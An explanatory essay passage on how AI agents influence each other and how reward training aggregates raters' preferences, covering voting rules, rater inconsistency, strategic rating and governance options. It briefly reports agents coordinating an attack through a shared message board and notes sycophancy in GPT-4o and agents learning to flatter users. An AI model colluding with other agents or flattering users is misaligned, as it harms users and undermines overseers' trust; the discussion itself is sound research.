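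According to reports summarized by Soffer and colleagues, the agents in the incident shared an identity, calling themselves "the swarm" or "the collective", and faced strong pressure to follow the group's norms. The experiments on group labels would predict something similar, but they used scripted peers and simple questions, so they can't show that the same process was at work.

The number of agents that joined doesn't measure how much they influenced each other, because agents built on the same or similar models, with the same task and the same kind of score, may try the same thing independently. The messages gave them a way to influence one another, and an agent that used another agent's file or plan clearly depended on it for that step. Measuring the overall effect would require knowing how many agents would have attempted the attack without the board. A safe simulation could estimate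 this by running matched groups with and without a shared channel.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that researchers should study how agents' prior knowledge and their interactions together shape group behavior. Language models start with extensive knowledge of how people behave in groups, unlike game-playing agents that start with almost none. A group of language models may therefore look organized before its members have learned anything from each other.

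The same difficulty applies to forums where only AI agents post, such as Moltbook. If many agents there start to use the same phrase or support the same cause, they may have copied each other, their owners may have told them to, or their models may already tend to do so in that setting. A useful study would show a post to some agents but not to otherwise identical ones, then compare what the two groups write after the post has left the first group's context.

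## Whose preferences the agent ends up following

The people who rate, correct and talk to an agent often want different things from it. A shared model still needs a single training target, so some aggregation rule has to combine their judgments. Elections use explicit rules for this, but developers often adopt one without choosing it, because the loss that training minimizes acts as an implicit aggregation rule, as An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

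### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters disagree, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks below it.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

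| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda points per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A beats each rival in a majority vote, but B has the most points because nobody ranks it last.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the reward model also scores B highest. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so the answer with the most wins must end up with the highest score. In the example, the scores are 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, although only 45% do. No three scores can reproduce all the percentages in the table, and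 these come closest.

The result assumes that data is unlimited, that the model can give each answer any score, and that every pair is compared equally often. If some answers come up more often than others, an answer's points depend on which answers it is usually compared with. In the example, B outranks A only if C makes up more than 10% of the answers the developer samples for comparison. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so extra copies of C could change the winner from A to B, even though every rater prefers B to C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

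The result also depends on how many judgments each rater supplies, because the model gives every judgment equal weight. A wins on points only if its supporters supply more than two thirds of the judgments. If each of A's 55 supporters judged 20 sets of comparisons and each of the other 45 raters judged 10, A's supporters would supply 71% of the judgments. A would then beat B by 1.42 points to 1.29, even though no rater's preferences had changed.

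Some developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. A beats two rivals and B beats one, so A wins. What looks like data cleaning can therefore determine whose favourite the agent learns to produce.

Neither rule is simply correct. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which can protect a minority from an answer it strongly dislikes. Critics say it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

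Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, most of whom come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the rest better off by 50 points each. Mentioning it would then benefit users by 9.2 points on average, but they would vote four to one against it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

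The same problem arises when raters apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half were about which was less harmful. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on judgments of harm. But the model trained only on harm was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers.

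To address this, the researchers predicted a range of scores for each answer. A wide range shows that raters disagreed or used different standards. When the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of this range, the harmful answer scored higher for only 13% of the prompts, and the model's accuracy at recognizing helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. The method reveals disagreement, but the researchers chose to handle it by using the low end of the range. This choice effectively gives a veto to whoever objects most, which suits questions of safety better than matters of taste.

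Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has rated, which can make them violate a basic requirement of voting rules. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Because the same parameters have to fit every comparison, the model may get a unanimous judgment wrong in order to fit others better. The Borda result is therefore a better guide to the goal of this training than to what a particular model has learned.

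### Who is counted and what a rating measures

No aggregation rule can count people who never rate anything. Research datasets now draw on a broader range of raters. PRISM, for example, collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. But a broader sample also brings more disagreement, which training then has to compress into one score.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure what that compression loses in Malaysia. For example, the country's independence could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They recruited 20 Malaysians and had three of them judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. For 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would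 discard the other acceptable ones.

This number is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers, almost exactly what Chua and colleagues found. The count therefore shows that people often accept several answers when a survey allows it. Only the participants' written reasons can provide evidence that the answers reflect different cultural or historical viewpoints.

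A rating may also not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One PRISM participant rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm and a differently worded version 0. Across pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

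In PluriHarms, errors like these did not cancel out. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than the less consistent half did. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency had little to do with the raters' demographics or politics, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting different groups.

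We can't yet conclude that the filtered verdicts are the right ones. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent without judging carefully, which could explain part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether filtering makes a better reward model. But the filter does affect whose judgments count, because removing inconsistent raters also removes many of the more lenient ones.

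### Raters who vote strategically

An aggregation rule can give raters a reason to lie about their preferences, and the Borda count is well known for this. In the example with three answers, A's supporters could pretend that they like B least. A would keep its 1.10 points, B would fall from 1.45 to 0.90, and C would rise to 1.00, so A would win. Unlike attackers who plant false claims through votes, these raters only want the agent to follow their real preferences more closely.

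*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that learn each rater's preferences and then maximize the raters' average benefit. In one of its examples, two raters each care about a different quality of an answer and nothing else. We can call these qualities detail and warmth. One answer has half a unit of each, and the other has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth.

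| | Balanced answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real value to the rater who wants detail | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Real value to the rater who wants warmth | 0.50 | 0 |
| Real total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the method chooses the balanced answer. If the first rater chooses as though they dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the method chooses the detailed answer. The first rater gains a quarter of a point and the other loses half a point. The researchers prove that with more raters, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, eliminate almost all the benefit of the best policy.

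A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof rule will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. That person may want something everyone else dislikes, and the two options may both be nearly worthless.

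The theorem allows for every possible combination of preferences, so a method can do better if it rules some of them out. Suppose three people want a room at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. The average is 21, and the third person can raise it to 26 by asking for 40. The median is 20 whether that person says 25 or 40. Similarly, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of how much raters value each quality they might care about, and allow for errors in estimating those values. This works if the agent can adjust each quality independently, which is a strong assumption because a more detailed answer, for instance, is usually also longer.

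The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. With enough raters and comparisons, the agent's policy also approaches the best one. The paper proves these results mathematically but doesn't test the method on a language model.

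Another way to remove the incentive to lie is to pick one rater at random and have the agent do what that person wants. Economists call this rule random dictatorship. Lying can't help a rater, because their report matters only if they are picked, and then they do best by telling the truth. If all the raters agree, the agent does what they all want.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary training on pooled comparisons can amount to random dictatorship, in which one person chosen at random decides. Suppose 70% of the judgments favour one option over another, and training produces a model that chooses that option 70% of the time. On average, people fare as they would if the model picked a judgment at random and followed it. This is a random dictatorship if raters always choose the option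 they prefer and each rater's share of the judgments is the same on every question. A rater who supplies 5% of the judgments then has a 5% chance of being the dictator.

This is compatible with the claim that existing methods reward lying, because the results concern different methods. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two options at a time, in proportion to the raters' judgments, and that it meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. The incentive to lie returns when a developer trains the model to pursue the highest score among many answers, because raters can then affect which answer wins by misreporting their views of the others. Developers usually want the model to favour high-scoring answers, so the equivalence describes a limiting case and does not show that ordinary training is safe from strategic raters.

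Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel. If 99 people each gain 1 point from one option, and one person gains 1,000 from a second option, random dictatorship chooses the first 99% of the time. The average total is about 108 points, compared with 1,000 for always choosing the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit in the worst case. The loss was limited in the four sets of real judgments they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, accidents involving self-driving cars, and chatbot answers.

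In the chatbot data, with 2,387 raters, some people did worse under random dictatorship than if the model had chosen at random. Some also did worse than random choice under ordinary pooled training and under a policy that maximized the total benefit. A developer can prevent this by requiring a minimum outcome for everyone, though this lowers the average somewhat. But someone has to set that minimum, just as someone has to decide how many judgments each rater supplies. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who that should be.

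### When influence runs in both directions

Voting rules treat people's preferences as fixed, but an agent and its users can influence each other for months. The averaging model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 is a simple way to think about this. In the model, each party repeatedly moves part of the way towards the others. The model is not evidence that people or agents behave this way.

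Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on some question and a user at 100. In each round, the agent moves 20% of the way towards the user, and the user moves 5% of the way towards the agent.

| Round | Agent | User |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 95 |
| 2 | 35 | 91.25 |
| 5 | 61.0 | 84.7 |
| 10 | 75.5 | 81.1 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 |

The final position is a weighted average of the two starting positions, 80% the user's and 20% the agent's. The user's weight is the agent's rate of movement divided by the sum of both rates, or 20 / (20 + 5). If both moved at a tenth of the speed, they would take longer but end up in the same place. The slower party therefore has more influence over the outcome, regardless of whose view is better.

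If the user never moves, the agent ends up at 100, however slowly it learns. The same happens in a group. Suppose 99 users start at 0 and move 5% of the way towards the agent each round, while one user stays at 100. The agent moves 20% of the way towards the average of all 100 users each round. The agent and the other 99 users eventually end up at 100 too, but after about 1,700 rounds they have only reached 50. At one round a day, that would take nearly five years, and by then new evidence, new users or a new version of the model would probably have changed the result.

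Some experiments fit this pattern. The model that learned from a simulated user's reactions did all the adapting, because that user couldn't be persuaded. The language-model shaper in the prisoner's dilemma updated less often than its learner and earned close to its maximum payoff, though the researchers didn't test whether updating less often was the reason.

Other results don't fit the averaging model, which predicts that positions change gradually. Language models that face disagreement from their peers sometimes hold their position and then switch abruptly. Small committed minorities can also stall when agents follow the majority of their recent partners, while in the averaging model even one person who never changes position eventually wins everyone over. The model therefore probably exaggerates the power of a lone holdout when agents choose between distinct options. It also leaves out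 facts, which give people and agents a reason to change position regardless of what others think.

These experiments don't give realistic values for the two rates, because the researchers chose how easily the simulated users could be persuaded. Measuring both rates would require following real people and an agent that learns from them over many conversations, with a comparison group whose agent doesn't learn.

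A developer can also be the party that never moves. Suppose the agent starts at the developer's position, 0, and each round moves 5% of the way back towards it and 20% of the way towards the user. If the user stays at 100, the agent settles at 80. But if the user also moves 5% of the way towards the agent each round, both eventually end up at 0, and the user reaches 50 after about 60 rounds. A small, constant pull from the developer could therefore outweigh a much stronger pull from a user who is open to persuasion. The penalty that keeps a model close to its original version during training has this kind of effect.

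### Pooling, personalizing, voting or writing it down

One way to decide whose preferences count is to pool everyone's judgments and give all users the same model. This makes it harder for any one person to bend the model, and a common standard is hard to avoid when an answer affects people other than the user. The main drawback, as the college example shows, is that the majority's mild preference can deprive a minority of something it needs. Defenders can reply that a shared model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. It could give both dates for Malaysia's independence, or mention the grant only to students who might qualify. But training will produce such answers only if raters reward them or the developer asks for them in some other way. A large number of votes also doesn't guarantee a good standard. In April 2025, users' pooled votes probably helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic.

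Personalization avoids much of the need for a compromise by letting the agent adapt to each user. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer forms of it, including saved memories. It works well for matters that concern only the user, such as the length or tone of an answer. It can't settle who should receive a kidney, because people with different personal agents would still need one decision. A more serious worry is that the agent learns what its user approves of, including flattery or encouragement of a harmful wish, and may change what the user wants. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a person may have no stable preference for the agent to learn. Developers could limit personalization to style and let users inspect and delete what the agent has stored. This would prevent some of the harm, but the line between style and substance isn't always clear. A preference for encouraging answers, for example,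 could affect whether the agent mentions a risk.

A third approach is to ask the public, through a vote or a discussion among a representative group. People can then see and debate the rule for combining their views, and discussion lets them form a view before anyone records it. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people worldwide to judge how its models should behave and compared their views with its own written rules. The company then decided which of the resulting changes to adopt, so the process was closer to a consultation than a vote.

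Two objections to public votes also apply to ordinary training: every voting rule has known failures, and no group can vote on more than a tiny fraction of what users will ask. Ordinary training implicitly uses a voting rule and generalizes from a limited set of judgments. Asking each person for more than one comparison could help. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is bitterly divided, whereas two can be enough under suitable conditions. They also describe a rule for cases where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model chooses among the three at random, with probabilities that no alternative mixture can beat by majority vote.

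Finally, the developer can write down how the agent should behave and give that text priority over what users want. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users, although users can change many default behaviours. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally gives Anthropic the most trust, then businesses, then users. It doesn't treat this as a strict ranking, and it gives users some protections that businesses can't remove.

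The obvious objection is that nobody elected these companies. A written text doesn't avoid aggregating preferences either, because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, someone has to choose the principles and decide what to do when they conflict. The best reply is that readers can inspect and criticize a public text, which they can't do with the rule hidden in a reward model. The text also gives the agent a reason to refuse what a user would reward, such as encouragement to stop taking a medicine. But it affects the agent only through training and instructions. If the training also rewards users' approval, the agent may seek approval instead of following the text.

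The large developers combine these approaches, so it matters which one prevails when they conflict. A company could let users personalize the agent's tone, use pooled ratings to judge quality, and consult the public about contested topics, while setting the limits with its own rules. Users would then influence much of what the agent does, but only within those limits.
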